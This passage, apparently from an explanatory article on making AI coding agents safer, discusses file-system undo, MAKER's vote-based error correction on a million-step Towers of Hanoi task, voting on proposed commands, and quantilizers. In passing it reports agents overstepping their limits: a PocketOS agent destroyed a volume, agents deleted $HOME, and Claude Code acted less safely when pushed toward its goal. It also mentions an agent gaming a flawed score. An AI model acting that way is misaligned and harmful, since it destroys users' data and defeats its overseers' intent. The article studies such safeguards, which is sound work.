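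These tests suit YoloFS better than many real blunders would. The harm came from commands rigged to do hidden damage, so the list of changes included some the agent didn't expect. An agent that deletes backups because it mistakes them for leftover files will expect to see them on the list, so reading it won't reveal the mistake. The user then has to catch the error in the final review. A program played the user in these experiments, so they don't show whether tired people would read a list of 400 changed files more carefully than they read permission prompts.

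YoloFS also covers only files. It could have undone the $HOME deletions, but not PocketOS's loss, because that agent deleted the volume through a web service. Zhong and colleagues suggest that databases and cloud services could likewise offer a view of what changed, a way to reverse it, and a gate in front of whatever can't be reversed.

### Small steps and votes

Undo reverses an error after it happens. Checks during a task can keep an early error from spreading, as failing tests do for coding agents. A fresh context also helps, since models in Sinha's experiment did better when they saw only their latest turns, but it can leave out an important instruction.

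Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took both ideas to an extreme. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In earlier experiments, the performance of leading models working alone had collapsed beyond five or six disks.

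MAKER starts a new call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every move. The call contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returns one move and the new position. MAKER collects several answers and accepts one when it leads every other answer by three votes. It discards any answer that is too long or badly formatted, because both are signs that the model's reasoning has gone wrong.

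Suppose each answer is right with probability p and all the wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case. The chance that the right answer is first to lead by k votes is then

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With p at 99.9%, close to what the model achieved on short answers, small increases in k make an enormous difference:

| Required lead | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of a perfect game |
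|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | About 1 in a million | About 35% |
| 3 votes | About 1 in a billion | About 99.9% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only a few more votes per step. This requires splitting the work finely. If each call had to produce many moves, two answers would seldom match exactly, and the computation needed to find a winner would rise exponentially with the number of moves per call.

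The formula assumes independent errors, but errors on a few moves were not independent. These moves were much harder for the model than the rest, for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Throwing out confused answers helped mainly with this problem, by reducing the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

Several features of the puzzle and the setup made the result possible. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. They also knew in advance what counted as one step. A complete description of the situation fitted into a short prompt, so no call needed information from earlier calls. On every move, the model was more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. Otherwise, adding votes would have made a wrong answer more likely to win.

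Office work seldom has all of these features. A prompt can't hold the complete state of a company's servers, and many of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues examined had no clear first mistake for a vote to correct. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested execution, not planning. They report promising early results with agents that multiply large numbers by breaking up the problem themselves.

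#### Votes about actions

MAKER could tolerate wrong answers because an answer that loses the vote has no effect, but an action has an effect even if the other agents would have voted against it. Suppose three agents each have an independent 1% chance of wrongly deciding to delete a folder. If they vote first and the majority decides, the folder is lost about 0.03% of the time. If each agent acts on its own decision, the folder is lost about 3% of the time, which is about three times as often as with one agent.

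The agents could instead vote on a proposed command before anyone runs it. This would catch a mistyped path, because few copies would make the same typo. It would help much less with a misleading database name, because similar models tend to be misled in the same way.

A file system like YoloFS can give each agent its own view of the same files, so that several agents could do the work separately and a vote or a user could pick which set of changes to keep. Actions that affect only files would then be proposals until that choice is made.

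### Does it help to optimize less?

Another approach changes how the agent chooses actions. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer as a safer alternative to an agent that always picks the highest-scoring action. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), explains the idea. A quantilizer starts from a trusted base distribution, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random according to its weight.

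If q is 1, the quantilizer copies the base. As q approaches 0, it comes close to choosing the best-scoring action the base would ever take.

The guarantee follows in two steps. Let D(a) be the chance that the base takes action a, and Q(a) the chance that the quantilizer does. The actions that survive the cut have a combined weight of q, so their weights have to be divided by q to add up to 1. (If the cut falls in the middle of an action's weight, that action gets a little less.) All other actions get zero. As Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out, it follows that for every action

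Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now let h(a) be the harm from action a, with h never below zero. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (expected harm of the base) / q

Suppose the base has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster each time it chooses.

| Agent | Chance of disaster per choice |
|---|---|
| Copies the base (q = 1) | 1 in 10,000 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | At most 1 in 1,000 |
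| Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | At most 1 in 100 |
| Always takes the top-scoring action | Up to certainty |

The chance of disaster reaches the limit of 1 in 100 if, for example, one of 10,000 equally likely actions is disastrous and happens to score best. That action is then among the top 100, so the quantilizer picks it one time in 100, while an agent that maximizes the score picks it every time.

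The top row of the table matters most for blunders. With no optimization, each choice still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, so a million choices lead to about 100 disasters. If the base is a human administrator who occasionally mistypes a path, an agent that copies the administrator will occasionally do the same.

Choosing by score can make such slips rarer or more common. If the typo doesn't affect the score, it will be about as frequent among the top 1% of actions as among all of them. If the score penalizes the typo as harmful, the quantilizer may never pick it. But if the task is to free disk space, deleting the wrong folder may score very well, so the quantilizer may pick it more often. The guarantee limits how much harm optimizing can add in that case, but it doesn't ensure less harm than the base.

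Quantilization also weakens over long tasks. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If an agent quantilizes each of ten steps separately with q = 0.1, a particular ten-step sequence can become up to ten billion times as likely as under the base distribution. Quantilizing once over whole plans avoids this, but requires a trusted distribution over them.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games with flawed scores. In one, a car was supposed to reach a finish line but earned points for being far to the right, and an agent trained on this score learned to park on the right-hand hill. Quantilizers beat the score-maximizing agents in all three games. Compared with plain imitation of human players, they did clearly better in one game, at q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two.

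Nobody seems to have built a quantilizer for agents like Codex or Claude Code. In a 2026 discussion in Forethought's newsletter, a researcher who proposes a related kind of cautious AI says how to train one is still an open problem.

The idea seems better suited to preventing overreach than blunders. Few administrators would respond to a login error as the PocketOS agent did, so an agent that stayed close to their habits would rarely do so either. The Cornell pilot also supports this, since Claude Code behaved less safely when it had to keep going until it reached its goal. But an agent that gets $HOME wrong while clearing a temporary folder is doing a task administrators do all the time, and it isn't pushing hard toward a goal.
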